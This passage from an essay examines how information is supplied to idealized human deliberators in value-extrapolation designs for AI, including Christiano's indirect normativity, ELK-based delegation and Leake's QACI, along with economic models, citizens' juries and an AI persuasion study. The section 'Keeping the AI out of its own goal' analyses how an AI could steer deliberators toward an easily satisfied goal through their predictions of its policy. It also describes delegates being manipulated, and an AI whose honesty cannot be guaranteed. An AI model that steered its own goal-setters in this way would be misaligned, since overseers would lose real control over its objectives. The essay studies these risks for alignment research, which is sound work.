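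The supplier should therefore tell the first panel about pain and the second about forests. But it needs the weights to know which panel it is serving, and the weights are part of what the extrapolation was meant to reveal.

The supplier could work from the panel's present weights and revise those weights as the panel changes. This would not be enough, because vivid knowledge can change what people care about as well as what they believe about farming, as in Rosati's example of the two ways of life. A panel that gives cricket pain a weight of 2 gets the report on forests and never reads the material that might have raised the weight to 6. Two panels that would have agreed after reading everything can therefore continue to disagree, because each gets the report that its initial values make relevant.

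### Rules for what to volunteer

To avoid judging relevance, the designers might give the supplier a mechanical rule, such as answering only what the panel asks. The panel must then judge what is relevant, and it may not be ready to do so. Citizens' juries are small groups, chosen partly at random, who hear witnesses and make recommendations on a public issue. Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020), in *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, note that jurors may struggle at first to identify what they need to know, and may pick witnesses who support the views they already hold.

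This rule leaves open how literally the supplier should read a question. Suppose that injured insects never guard their wounds but often stop feeding. If the panel asks whether injured insects guard their wounds, a literal supplier just says no. A more generous one assumes the panel is looking for signs of pain and adds that the insects often stop feeding. The more generously the designers let the supplier interpret questions, the more of the judgment about relevance they give back to it.

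Another rule is to rank findings by how far the supplier expects each to change the panel's mind. Suppose the supplier applies this rule to the ten findings, six of them favourable, and already knows what each one shows. At even odds, either kind of finding would move the panel equally far. If the supplier sends a favourable one, the panel's probability rises to 0.67. Another favourable finding would then raise it by 0.13, to 0.80, while an unfavourable one would lower it by 0.17, to 0.50. The supplier therefore sends an unfavourable one, which returns the panel to even odds, and the pattern repeats. After eight findings the panel has read four of each kind and its probability is 0.50, the lowest that any eight of the ten could produce. It reaches 0.80 only after the last two findings, both favourable.

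If the designers measured change by the factor by which the odds rise or fall, all ten findings would count as a factor of two and tie. The ranking therefore depends on a hidden choice of unit. The rule also favours whatever affects the panel most, so the film of a dying insect would rank above the table of deaths whenever the film had more effect.

Random sampling doesn't require a forecast of the panel's reactions, but it requires a list to sample from. If the ten findings are in ten separate documents among ten million, a random sample of a hundred documents will include one of them about once in ten thousand attempts. The designers would have to narrow the list first, perhaps to documents about insects' minds, which would mean judging relevance themselves. They must also decide what counts as one item, because a scientist who splits a study into four papers gives it about four times the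 chance of selection.

None of these rules determines when the panel should stop. Suppose the supplier narrows the list to the ten findings and shuffles them, and the panel again stops at 0.80 or 0.20. In about 21 per cent of the possible orders, it stops at 0.20 even though reading everything would have taken it to 0.80. This is close to the error rate to expect from a panel that stops at 80 per cent, so whoever sets the threshold is also choosing an error rate.

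### Why two partisans may search harder than one neutral investigator

In the cases so far, the supplier already had the findings. Often it would have to look for them, which takes effort. An AI doesn't get tired, but searching uses computing time, and training that rewards quick answers gives it a reason to search less.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) compares hiring one investigator to examine both sides of a question with hiring an advocate for each side. In a simplified version of its model, the panel can increase the protection of insects, reduce it or leave it unchanged. Investigating either side costs *K* and, with probability *x*, produces evidence that the panel can check. If the panel receives evidence on only one side, it changes protection in that direction. If it receives evidence on both sides or on neither, it leaves protection unchanged. The panel cannot see how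 hard anyone searched, so payment can depend only on its decision.

Start with one investigator, who earns *w* whenever the panel moves in either direction and so has no reason to prefer one direction. After searching one side, the investigator gets paid with probability *x*. After searching both, the probability is 2*x*(1 − *x*), since one search must succeed and the other fail. The second search therefore adds only

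2*x*(1 − *x*) − *x* = *x*(1 − 2*x*)

to the chance of payment, because it may turn up evidence that cancels the first. To make the second search worthwhile, *w* must be at least *K*/(*x*(1 − 2*x*)).

With *x* = 0.3 and *K* = 3, the second search adds 0.12 to the chance of payment, so *w* must be at least 25. At *w* = 25, the investigator is paid with probability 0.42, which gives an expected payment of 10.5 for work that costs 6. If *x* is 0.5 or more, the second search adds nothing to the chance of payment or lowers it, so no reward of this kind will work. Paying for an unchanged decision as well would not help, since the investigator could earn that money by doing nothing.

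The panel could instead hire two advocates and pay each one only if it moves toward her position. An advocate succeeds if she finds evidence and her opponent doesn't, which has probability *x*(1 − *x*), or 0.21. She earns nothing if she stays idle. A payment of *K*/(*x*(1 − *x*)), about 14.3, just covers her costs, so the panel expects to pay the two advocates 6 in total.

| Chance that a search succeeds | Expected payment to one investigator | Expected payment to two advocates |
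| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 6.75 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 10.5 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 18 | 6 |
| 0.5 or more | No payment is enough | 6 |

The investigator also has a motive to hide evidence, because if both searches succeed, she gets paid only by withholding one of the results. An advocate has no such motive to withhold the evidence she was hired to find, though she would withhold anything she came across that helped the other side. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper, extends the comparison to contracts that pay for the information itself and again finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

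The argument depends on the panel being unable to see the supplier's work. The designers of an AI supplier can record its searches and require it to spend equal computing time on each side, which removes much of the problem. But equal time doesn't guarantee equal care, and the designers can't easily tell a thorough search that found nothing from a cursory one. Scoring the supplier's answers for accuracy wouldn't help, because finding a fact nobody had asked about wouldn't raise its score.

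Advocates would bring back the stake in the outcome that the designers wanted to remove. Someone must also decide which sides get an advocate. With one advocate for more protection and one for less, the panel may never hear the case for protecting bees but not crickets.

### When competition between suppliers works

Partisans do less harm if their rivals expose what they leave out. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when this happens. They assumed that the decision maker can verify the information suppliers provide, so a supplier can withhold a finding but cannot fake one.

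If the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed, competition may be unnecessary. Suppose one supplier holds all ten findings about insects and wants the panel to say yes. The panel knows this and treats every withheld finding as unfavourable. If the supplier shows all six favourable findings, the panel infers that the other four are unfavourable and reaches 0.80, whereas if it shows only five, the panel assumes five on each side and stays at 0.50. The supplier therefore shows all six, and the panel reaches the right probability even though its only source is biased.

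A panel that counts only what it reads would reach odds of 2^6, or 64 to 1, a probability of 0.98. A second supplier who also wanted a yes would add nothing. One who wanted a no would produce the four unfavourable findings and bring the panel back to 0.80. This fits another of Milgrom and Roberts's results, that sufficiently opposed interests can make up for a decision maker's lack of sophistication. But the opponent can supply only the evidence it has. If it had found only two of the unfavourable findings, the panel would end at odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. Deliberators who cannot learn what lies outside their reading are like this simpler panel, so they would need the opponent more.

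Suppliers who can commission new studies, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor could, have more options. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that competition among such suppliers can increase or reduce what the decision maker learns. It identifies a condition that guarantees an outcome no less informative than collusion would produce, whatever the suppliers want. Roughly, each supplier must be able to bring about any more informative outcome by itself, whatever the others do.

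Suppose the condition holds, every possible study is available, and the panel will take insects' interests into account if the probability that they count is at least 0.80. When the probability is above 0 but below 0.80, the supplier who wants a yes gains from another study that sometimes raises it to 0.80. When it is at least 0.80 but below 1, the supplier who wants a no gains from a study that may lower it to just below 0.80. For example, if the probability is 0.80, a study could have a 5 per cent chance of proving that the interests count and otherwise lower the probability to 0.79. One supplier or the other always wants another study until the panel is certain, so together they reveal everything. In practice, they could reveal only what the available studies can show.

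The condition fails when suppliers hold information that is useful only in combination. Suppose one supplier has readings from a hundred numbered crickets, and another has a list of which crickets received a painkiller. If each expects the other to stay silent, neither gains by publishing, because one dataset alone can't inform the panel. This is true even if both would prefer the panel to be informed.

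Adding suppliers may also help only slowly, or even do harm. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), suppliers compete for a customer by revealing the quality of their own proposals. They reveal more as their number grows, but reveal everything only in the limit of infinitely many suppliers. The economist Mark Thordal-Le Quement studies a decision maker who pays to consult experts one after another, cannot verify what they say and cannot tell which of them are biased. A biased expert then has a reason to imitate an unbiased one, so that the decision maker stops consulting others. As a result, having more experts, more trustworthy experts or cheaper consultations can leave the decision maker worse off.

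### Information and discussion in citizens' juries

Citizens' juries give some evidence of how much the supply of information affects a group's conclusions. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) analysed a jury of twelve residents of Far North Queensland, Australia. The jury considered the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through coastal rainforest. The jurors spent a day on briefings and a visit to the road, two days questioning witnesses, and a final day discussing the evidence and writing their report. They completed surveys at the start, after questioning the witnesses, and at the end.

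In *Deliberation in the Wilderness*, Niemeyer and Blamey (2005) report how each of the twelve jurors ranked five options for the road, from sealing it with bitumen to closing it. At the start, seven ranked closure last and two ranked it first. At the end, seven ranked it first. Goodin and Niemeyer found that attitudes changed more in the information phase than in the formal discussion. Landemore and Mercier write in *Talking it out with others vs. deliberation within* that critics of deliberative democracy cite such work to argue that private reflection changes minds more than debate does.

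The result doesn't isolate the effect of information. During the information phase, the jurors also reflected, talked among themselves and prepared questions for the witnesses. This phase came first, when they had the most left to learn, and no comparison group discussed the issue before hearing witnesses.

An accident on the first day shows how an unintended selection can matter. The jurors' bus was running late, so it turned back 10 kilometres before the river and they missed a planned visit to the communities that use the road. Instead, they got out on a steep stretch in the forest. Niemeyer and Blamey think this stop made at least some jurors start thinking seriously about the issue. One juror, who went on to rank closure first, said, "I didn't really learn much new but the site visit was good." The jurors later heard the communities' side, but only as testimony from two mayors and a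 local councillor in a meeting room.

Three juries in Scotland, with 47 members in total, discussed wind farms in 2013 and 2014. One met near an existing wind farm, one near a proposed site and one in a town with neither. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues surveyed the jurors at the start and after the information, reflection and discussion phases (*The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, 2021). In all three juries, the information phase influenced opinions most. But the size and direction of the changes also depended on who was on the jury, which makes it hard to assume that the evidence would move any jury towards the same answer.

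Roberts and colleagues examined how these juries recruited their witnesses and compared them with nine other projects. They prefer jurors to identify the witnesses themselves, and think the worst option is for the body that commissioned the jury to recommend them. In Scotland a supervising board drew up the list of candidates. The organisers approached 25 people to get seven witnesses, and used a board member as one of the seven because they could find nobody else. Most of those who declined had no time. All seven were men, and none appeared simply as a resident with experience of living near a wind farm.

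Each jury heard two witnesses in favour of wind farms, two against and one "neutral" witness who explained the background. The jurors found the neutral witness helpful, but they and other witnesses questioned his neutrality. Organisers of similar reviews in Oregon also had trouble finding neutral witnesses, and advocates there doubted the neutrality of those the organisers found. Roberts and colleagues suggest that people with strong views have more reason to testify without pay. The witnesses they interviewed disliked the pairing of opponents, and most thought the issue had more than two sides.

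Even when jurors choose their witnesses, somebody has usually prepared the list they choose from. In South Australia, a jury of 50 considering nuclear fuel chose witnesses from 85 people who had made submissions to an official inquiry. Anyone who had not made a submission was not on the list, however useful their evidence might have been.

The comparison with idealized deliberators is limited in several ways. An AI supplier could testify without a free Saturday or a personal cause, and could answer questions for as long as the panel liked. Jurors know their own towns and can ask a neighbour between sessions, whereas a hypothetical panel may have no source except the supplier. Most importantly, the surveys measure how far opinions moved, but nobody has a figure like the 0.80 in the insect case to show whether they moved closer to what fully informed jurors would think.

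### Language models as informants

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied a much less neutral supplier. In four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, they compared AI systems with human persuaders, including world champion debaters and professional fundraisers. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI or a human who argued for it. The researchers told the AIs to persuade by providing information.

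In the first experiment, the AIs moved opinion 4.6 points further than the elite debaters. In the second, the researchers made some of the AIs roughly match the debaters' speed and message length. These AIs averaged 55 words a message instead of 294, and took about 90 seconds to reply instead of less than one second. Their effect fell by 4.2 points, which left them as persuasive as coached debaters.

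The AIs in this comparison had the same aim and argued about the same issues, but those with a limit on speed and length changed people's minds less and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. A supplier's designer might set the length of its answers for the reader's convenience, without expecting this to affect what the reader concludes. The experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

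Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75 per cent. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the other party had lied or made things up. An honest supplier would avoid deliberate falsehoods, but if its audience responds to the number of claims, six trivial points might still persuade it more than four important ones.

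The experiments do not directly show what happens when a system informs people without trying to persuade them. The comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political subject, and no group received information about the policy from an AI that wasn't arguing for a side. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which conversations with general-purpose chatbots shifted political views. To measure the effect of a disinterested supplier, researchers could instruct a model only to answer questions about the same policies, vary which facts it volunteered and how many, and see whether people's conclusions differed.

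The persuasion also faded. Five to ten months later, the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again. Among those who replied, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If idealized deliberators forget or reconsider in a similar way, their answer will depend on how long after the last briefing the extrapolation records it, so the designers would have to choose that interval too.

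## Designs in which the deliberators choose what to investigate

Deliberators who run their own inquiry don't need a supplier to guess which facts matter to them. In the cricket-farming case, a panel that came to care more about forests than about pain could ask for the other study.

Paul Christiano has proposed several designs of this kind since 2012, and Tamsin Leake, who worked on AI alignment at the organisation Orthogonal, has proposed another. The designs differ in who deliberates, what that person can consult and what the AI finally receives.

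### One person and an unlimited computer

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to specify a precise goal for an AI. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way of working out what is valuable instead of a list of values. Christiano thought his proposal was the first precise goal that an AI could pursue without obviously terrible consequences, but he did not claim to have solved the problem of controlling AI.

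The definition joins a mathematical description of one person's brain to an idealized computer. The designers would collect data on the person, and the definition would pick out the simplest model that fits them. The modelled person can then write any program, run it for as long as it takes and read the result. Finally, she outputs a number, and the AI's goal is to maximize that number.

An AI can influence the number only if the person makes it depend on what the AI does. For instance, she could write a program that works out how the AI would behave in our world and then score that behaviour. An AI that understood the definition would see that good behaviour leads to a high score.

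At first the person has nobody to ask. One critic feared that the idealized computer might alter her to make something easier to explain. Christiano replied that the computer needs no intelligence, and that a version of Python with unlimited memory would do. It only returns the output of her programs, so she controls both what information she gets and how it is presented. He expects her to start by creating a pleasant place to work and a community to work with. She might copy herself, emulate other people, or find colleagues by simulating worlds like Earth.

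The AI only has to make good guesses about the outcome of the deliberation and does not have to run any of it, much as we can guess that such a person would object to torture without simulating her for a thousand years.

In *What is paul-boxing?*, a later online exchange, Christiano says newer ideas have mostly replaced his method of modelling the person. He considers the other part of the proposal, "explicit" extrapolation, more important. Explicit extrapolation means looking at what a person would actually do in a favourable environment.

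### Consulting one's own considered judgment

Christiano's Arbital essay discussing the weight of Mars describes a different arrangement. You have a few days to answer a question *Q*, and you can write programs, talk to a friend or run an experiment. You can also consult a function *J*, which immediately returns an answer to any question. Each question to *J* and each answer is a file of at most a gigabyte.

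Write *R*^*J*(*Q*) for the answer you would give to *Q* if you could consult *J*. Christiano says that *J* reflects your considered judgment if

*J*(*Q*) = *R*^*J*(*Q*) for every question *Q*,

or *J* = *R*^*J* for short. You would then gain nothing by thinking for a few more days with *J*'s help, because you would only arrive at the answer that *J* had already given.

His main example is chess. To find out whether White can force a win, you list White's legal moves and ask *J* about the position after each one. If White can force a win from any of those positions, the answer is yes. When it is Black's turn, the answer is yes only if White can force a win after every legal reply. If the position is checkmate, you answer from the rules. *J* is therefore right about finished games, which makes it right about positions one move from the end, then two, and so on back to the opening. Each question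 requires only a small step, even though nobody could search the whole game in a few days.

The equation does not always have exactly one solution. If you answered a question by asking *J* the same question and copying the reply, any answer would satisfy it. The same problem arises in chess if you forget that positions can repeat. Two positions that lead only to each other should count as a draw, but "White wins" is just as consistent for both. If you always contradicted *J*, no definite answer would work. Christiano therefore lets *J* give random answers. When *J* said yes with probability *p*, you would say yes with probability 1 − *p*, and the two are equal only at 1/2. With random answers allowed, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one solution, but it may not be a sensible one.

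The answers also depend on who is asking. A four-year-old who could consult her own considered judgment would still play terrible chess, and her views on political economy would hardly improve. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that an adult with a few days would not have this problem, because an adult knows to ask *J* how to approach a question and has time to use the reply. If he is wrong, the conclusions will depend heavily on which person is chosen and how many days they are given.

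To approximate *J*, Christiano imagines a very good predictor with a log of earlier questions and answers. Ninety-nine times in a hundred, the predictor just predicts what the person would write. The rest of the time, the person also works through a training question and adds the answer to the log. If the training questions were random strings, nearly all of them would be meaningless, so the predictor could get 99.999 per cent of them right and still fail on every real question. Christiano therefore has the predictor learn which questions people ask while answering other questions, and trains it on questions like those.

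### Delegating to tomorrow's self

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, start much closer to ordinary life. They suppose that researchers have trained an AI to answer questions about possible futures honestly, at least where people can understand the answers. You can't use such an AI to judge the distant future, because you may lack the necessary concepts, but you can judge how the next 24 hours would affect you.

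You look at the versions of yourself who might exist tomorrow in the futures the AI is considering. For example, you might get dinner if the AI locks the door and miss it if the AI leaves the door open. You choose the version you most want to decide on your behalf, *H*₁. Then *H*₁ chooses *H*₂ from the same range of futures, *H*₂ chooses *H*₃, and so on for a long time. A delegate who expects somebody else to decide more wisely can choose that person instead. The AI picks its action by predicting how much the last delegate would like it.

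Christiano and colleagues mention the question of whether an alien form of life is morally valuable, which closely resembles the insect panel's question. Today's person would check that tomorrow's self was safe, fed and still reasonable, and would leave the decision about insects to a much later delegate who knew more entomology.

The AI doesn't have to predict that decision. It has to keep people safe, acquire resources and keep options open until they know what they want. In the meantime, it follows people's current moral views on basic matters. If insects' interests do count, waiting harms the insects that people farm while they decide.

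Christiano has given two reasons for moving away from the 2012 version. His main concern was that an AI capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. He also worried, though less, that the hypothetical people in the definition live so differently from real people that they might reach bad conclusions.

An objection from 2012 illustrates this concern with a definition that contains only a cryptographic hash of the brain data and an instruction to search all possible data for a match. People would know that the person objects to torture, because they know the data came from a human. The AI could not infer this from the definition alone, so designers cannot assume that it will conclude everything that is obvious to them. Christiano had suggested that an AI could borrow people's models of one another or ask them. The critic replied that the AI would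 not know what to ask, and that nobody knew how to explain "torture" to it formally.

The 2021 version relies on easier predictions. The AI has to predict how ordinary people would react to the futures it is considering, and what would leave them with influence later. Christiano expects any power-seeking AI to be able to predict the latter. A critic objected that a long chain of favourites might end with someone in a very unlikely world, about whom the AI knew little. Christiano answered that he wants delegates who closely resemble the people who will actually exist, and who ideally couldn't tell from their surroundings that they were only part of a definition.

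But delegates who live in the same world as the AI can be manipulated by it or by others. A clever talker might lead one of them to a view he would not really endorse, or a virus might slowly change his values without visible symptoms. The AI's honest answers might not reveal such manipulation, because they cover only what people can understand, and a subtle scheme could look like chance to the person asking.

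Delegates may also have their own reasons to mislead. Suppose one discovers that his history went wrong. If he reports it, the AI will choose a different future, and he will never exist. Christiano says it is not clear how to handle this problem.

In *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, an exchange about the Alignment Research Center's plans for this research, Christiano says he would be happy if AI gave people the time, space and safety to work out what they want. He adds that every proposal he has seen to replace ordinary moral deliberation rather than help with it seemed really bad to him.

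### Living through the same day again

Leake's design, question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), uses one real day in one user's life. The AI first generates a large file of random data, perhaps a gigabyte, and sends it to the user's computer. Leake calls this file the question. The user spends a day with it and sends back another file, the answer.

The random file teaches the AI nothing about the user's values. Its purpose is to identify her. Almost certainly no other file in the world is the same, so the AI can use it to pick out a particular computer, day and person. The AI then pursues a goal defined by a counterfactual, which is what the user would have answered if the file had contained something else, such as the question "what should the utility function be?" (A utility function assigns a score to each outcome.)

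In the counterfactual day, the user opens the file, recognises the plan and starts work. She must return a mathematical formula by evening, but she doesn't have to finish the job, because her formula can call for the same day again with her notes as the question. In the new run she wakes with no memory of the earlier one, reads the notes, makes a little more progress and passes on a new file. She can also call for fifty runs at once, give each a different line of thought, and have another run compare the results.

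Leake likes that the core of the scheme involves no AI. Someone living before the industrial revolution could understand it as a way of sending messages to oneself on a fixed day in the past. A user who wants a more elaborate method of reflection can design one during the runs.

In Leake and Persson's mathematical version, the user's formula gives every action available to the AI a score between 0 and 1. The AI is unsure which world it is in, so the definition combines the scores from many hypotheses about the world, perhaps by averaging them.

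A commenter suggested picking one hypothesis at random instead of averaging over them, in case some lead to malicious answers. Suppose malicious answers have 5 per cent of the weight. Under random choice, they determine the AI's action one time in twenty and have no influence otherwise. Under averaging, they always have some influence, but they can reverse the AI's choice between two actions only if the other answers' scores for those actions are within about 0.05 of each other (0.05/0.95). The designers choose between these rules before anyone deliberates, although the rule helps determine which conclusions take effect.

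### Keeping the AI out of its own goal

In a sealed deliberation, the deliberators receive nothing from the AI, so the AI loses its simplest ways of steering its own goal. Christiano's 2012 definition fixes the brain and the computer and allows no later input, so the AI cannot send the person a message or add a false study to her reading. QACI gets similar protection by referring to a day before the AI started pursuing its goal.

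Wei Dai, a cryptographer who took part in the discussion of the 2012 version, saw that this might not be enough, because the deliberators can think about the AI even if they never hear from it. If they predict how it will respond to different goals and take those predictions into account, the AI's character affects what they choose and could, in principle, lead them to choose a goal that is easy to satisfy.

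For example, suppose the deliberators must choose between a demanding goal and an easy one. They value the demanding goal at 10 if the AI pursues it and at 1 if the AI neglects it. They value the easy goal at 4. The AI can score at most 0.6 on the demanding goal and 0.95 on the easy one.

| AI's policy | Deliberators' choice | Value to the deliberators | AI's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pursue whichever goal they choose | Demanding goal | 10 | 0.6 |
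| Pursue only the easy goal | Easy goal | 4 | 0.95 |

If the deliberators can work out which policy the AI follows, the AI does better with the policy of pursuing only the easy goal, which leaves the deliberators worse off. This happens even though the AI has sent them nothing. A causal diagram of the kind Everitt and colleagues use would not show this problem, because no arrow leads from the AI's decision to the deliberators.

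The danger depends on how the AI makes decisions, so designers would need to know how theirs does. An AI that decides what to do only once its goal is settled would pursue the demanding goal, because neglecting that goal would lower its score. But an AI that chooses a whole policy in advance, knowing that others will predict that policy, might refuse to pursue the goal.

One commenter replied that the deliberators should keep the AI from influencing them by taking no input, not simulating the AI, and producing their output blindly. In the example, they would choose the demanding goal whatever they expected the AI to do. Neglecting that goal would then only lower the AI's score, so the AI would have no reason to adopt the policy of pursuing only the easy one.

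Christiano answered that the deliberators would eventually let the AI in, because that is how they control it. They could watch a simulation of it reasoning about them before they set its score.

The two replies are compatible if we distinguish the final score from the people who decide how to calculate it. The AI should be able to affect its score, since otherwise it would have no reason to behave well, but it should not be able to affect those people while they are still choosing the rules. They could start with a strict ban on modelling the AI and relax it once they understood the risks. But they would have to judge for themselves when they understood enough, and since the deliberation is hypothetical, nobody outside it could warn them against relaxing the ban too early.

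QACI needs the same caution because Leake and Persson give the user's formula access to each hypothesis about the world, including the rules for how that world develops. A formula that calculated the future in enough detail would predict the AI's behaviour, which could let the AI influence the result through that prediction.

### What the deliberators can find out

Self-directed inquiry specifies who selects the information, but not what information is available. Christiano's chess example obscures this because every chain of questions ends in a position whose result follows from the rules. A chain of questions about insects might end with whether an injured bee stops feeding. If you have never observed this and cannot look it up, asking *J* will not help, because *J* only gives the answer you would reach with the same sources.

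| Design | Where a new fact about insects could come from | Could the AI's actions affect it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano's 2012 version | Memory, any files the designers include, and simulation | No |
| Considered judgment | A few days of reading, conversation and experiment, plus the machine's growing records | Yes |
| Delegation | Whatever people learn from then on, and the AI's answers | Yes |
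| QACI | One day's reading and experiment, plus recorded data about the world | Not if all the data predates the AI's actions |

A deliberator with unlimited computing power can fill many gaps in the store. If the person in the 2012 version had a bee's genome on file and an accurate enough theory of physics and biology, she might grow a bee in a simulation and run a behavioural study that nobody had run in reality.

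She might refuse, though. She wants to know whether insects can suffer, and if they can, injuring thousands of simulated bees could be a serious wrong. A commenter raised the same objection to finding Earth by simulating a vast range of possible worlds, arguing that no moral person would run the search because some of those worlds would be full of misery. The objection applies even though the AI would only reason about the search without carrying it out, because the person inside the hypothetical would still have to decide whether to begin.

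She also cannot use computing power to work out which possible world is ours. Suppose her memories and files fit a thousand possible worlds equally well, and cricket farms kill the insects painlessly in 500 of them. Even if she simulates all thousand in perfect detail, she will still put the probability of painless killing at 0.5. She needs an observation from our world, and the definition allows none after the designers have fixed it. The deliberators could instead make their conclusion conditional on the missing fact, but this approach has the same limits here as with any fixed store.

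QACI has a larger store of information, because the user spends her day in the real world and may be able to use the internet. At a hundred documents a day, she could read ten million in 100,000 runs, although in each run she would know of the earlier reading only through notes.

Experiments don't accumulate in the same way. Every run starts on the same morning and lasts one day, so if a cricket's wound takes two weeks to heal, the user can never observe it healed. She could try a thousand different one-day experiments in a thousand runs, but she could not combine fourteen runs into a two-week experiment. Considered judgment has the same limit, since Christiano imagines the same two days repeating for every question, though his machine can at least add new observations to its records as time passes.

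Leake and Persson also let the formula use two collections of data, one produced before the random file and the other afterwards but before the AI starts. The data is mainly meant to help the AI work out where it is, but the user can also refer to it without having read it. Her formula could instruct the AI to protect insects if the data shows that they guard their wounds, or it could pass a relevant extract to another run. Whoever decides what to record therefore determines, before the user starts work, part of the information her formula can use.

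They suggest that the AI might instead fetch parts of this data from the internet when it first needs them. This would give it access to far more information about the world than anyone could download beforehand, but it would weaken the seal. If the AI looked up an entry in an insect database a month after it began to act, the entry might depend on what the AI had done in that month.

Delegation has the most up-to-date information, because its delegates go on living in a world where people do research. They could wait for the cricket's wound to heal, repeat the study and ask a colleague to check it. But the AI influences that world, and it also answers the delegates' questions about possible futures. Although the delegates choose what to ask, they rely on an AI with a stake in the result, so they need it to answer honestly. The 2021 report assumes that it will, but nobody yet knows how to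 guarantee this.

### The outsourcing objection

Mitchell Porter, another participant in the 2012 discussion, thought Christiano's approach avoided the real work. He argued that researchers who want to know how to extrapolate human values should study the question now instead of handing it to imaginary copies of themselves on imaginary hardware. He compared the plan to fighting global warming by first building a city on the moon and giving its inhabitants the job. He also thought somebody would probably build a non-human AI before anyone could emulate a whole human brain.

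Porter proposed a more direct programme, in which researchers would find out how human beings make decisions, identify the essentials of that process, improve it by its own standards, and build the improved process into an AI. He pointed out that one would take the same approach to make an AI friendly to *C. elegans*, a tiny worm that biologists study closely. One would work out how the worm makes decisions and then how to weigh the interests of many worms. He saw no reason in principle to treat people differently, although the task would be far harder.

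Christiano's defenders answered the point about hardware well by noting that the AI only has to estimate the person's conclusion. People make reasonable guesses about what they will think tomorrow without simulating their own brains, and a powerful AI should be able to do at least as well. That still leaves another commenter's worry that an AI might use up a large part of the universe trying to improve its estimate.

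The reply does not answer Porter's other complaint, since the definition does omit the details of how to extrapolate values. Christiano accepted this omission because, with a catastrophe threatening, he preferred to concentrate on avoiding it and leave as much philosophy as possible to someone with more time. One of his supporters added that he would gladly switch to the direct approach if anyone found a promising way to start on it, but that so far he could see a promising way to start only on the indirect approach.

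Designers who delegate in this way must still choose the person, the working conditions and any files she starts with, and a poor choice of one may prevent her from correcting the others. Porter is right that these choices need study before anyone builds such an AI.

His own programme would also need a source of information. He describes the improved decision process in Yudkowsky's words, as what people would wish "if we knew more". Brain research might reveal how people turn beliefs and desires into decisions, but it would not show whether that process should use what people believed about newborns in 1980 or what they learned later.

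## How self-directed inquiry misses or distorts knowledge

Deliberators who direct their own inquiry can consult anything in the store, but only if they think to. Kornhauser, in *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance*, gives the example of Columbus, who in 1492 could ask whether the sea between Spain and China was empty. Presumably nothing he believed corresponded to the real map of the western hemisphere, so he could not have asked about Hispaniola, which he reached by pursuing a different question.

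Real people often learn things by accident or from others who tell them things they never asked about. Jill Lawson spoke about her son's operation even though the public hadn't asked whether surgeons gave babies anaesthetics. The person in Christiano's 2012 design has no one to volunteer such information until she creates people who might.

Running more copies of her helps if a question is unlikely to occur to her but still possible. Suppose she would think of asking about wounded insects on 2 per cent of days. With fifty copies, each running independently for one day, the probability that at least one would ask is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 0.64. With five hundred, it is almost certain. But if she would never ask because she grew up believing that insects are little machines, adding copies leaves the chance at zero.

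In his essay on Arbital, Christiano suggests getting around this by brute-force search. The deliberator divides all the possibilities into two groups, finds the best in each group by the same method, and compares the two winners. The groups can be as crude as proposals that start with "a" and proposals that start with "b". If she searches through possible questions this way, she no longer has to think of the right one, but she still has to recognise it.

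In a knockout among about a million candidate questions, the best one must win twenty comparisons in a row. If the deliberator gets each comparison right 99 per cent of the time, the best question survives with probability 0.99^20, or 0.82. If three copies of her judge each comparison and the majority decides, it survives more than 99 per cent of the time, provided that their mistakes are independent. But the copies share an upbringing, and mistakes that come from it are not independent. If they all think of insects as machines, they may rank a question about insects' wounds below one about the price of honey every time.

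Ahissar, in *Epistemic Perspectives on Democratic Participation, Freedom and Empowerment*, describes a related difficulty for voters. Their existing judgments can't be the main measure of how freely they choose their information, because that information helps to form those judgments. She also points out that attention is limited, and recommends more variety within what a person can take in at once. A deliberator who reads four papers a day would then get two on nerve cells and two on behaviour, instead of a choice between four of one and four of the other. Whoever assembles the four papers would then be making part of the selection that had been left to the deliberator.

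### Preferring agreeable evidence

People tend to choose evidence that agrees with them, even when they know the other side has evidence too. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 studies of this tendency, with just under 8,000 participants. In a typical experiment, people stated an opinion or made a decision, then picked articles from a list in which half supported that opinion or decision. The average preference for supporting information was *d* = 0.36, or about a third of a standard deviation.

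*Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* restates the *d* of 0.36 as 1.92 supporting items for every opposing one. Hart and colleagues converted choices into *d* by dividing the natural logarithm of the odds by 1.81, so a *d* of 0.36 corresponds to odds of e^(0.36 × 1.81), or 1.92 to 1.

A preference of this size can divide people who use the same library. Suppose two panels start very close to even odds, one leaning towards insects and the other against, and each reads six of the ten findings. If each favours findings that support its leaning by roughly two to one, the first panel reads four favourable findings and two unfavourable ones and reaches a probability of 0.80, while the second reads two favourable and four unfavourable and reaches 0.20. Both would end at 0.80 if they read all ten, so the preference does lasting harm only when there is too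 much to read or the panel stops early, as it usually will with ten million documents in the store.

Results vary widely around this average. In one 1965 experiment, people who had just received support for their view strongly preferred opposing information (*d* = −1.50), while those whose view had just been strongly challenged preferred supporting information (*d* = 1.04). Across all the studies, the bias was weaker after people received support, and among people who were open-minded, confident, or not much attached to the view.

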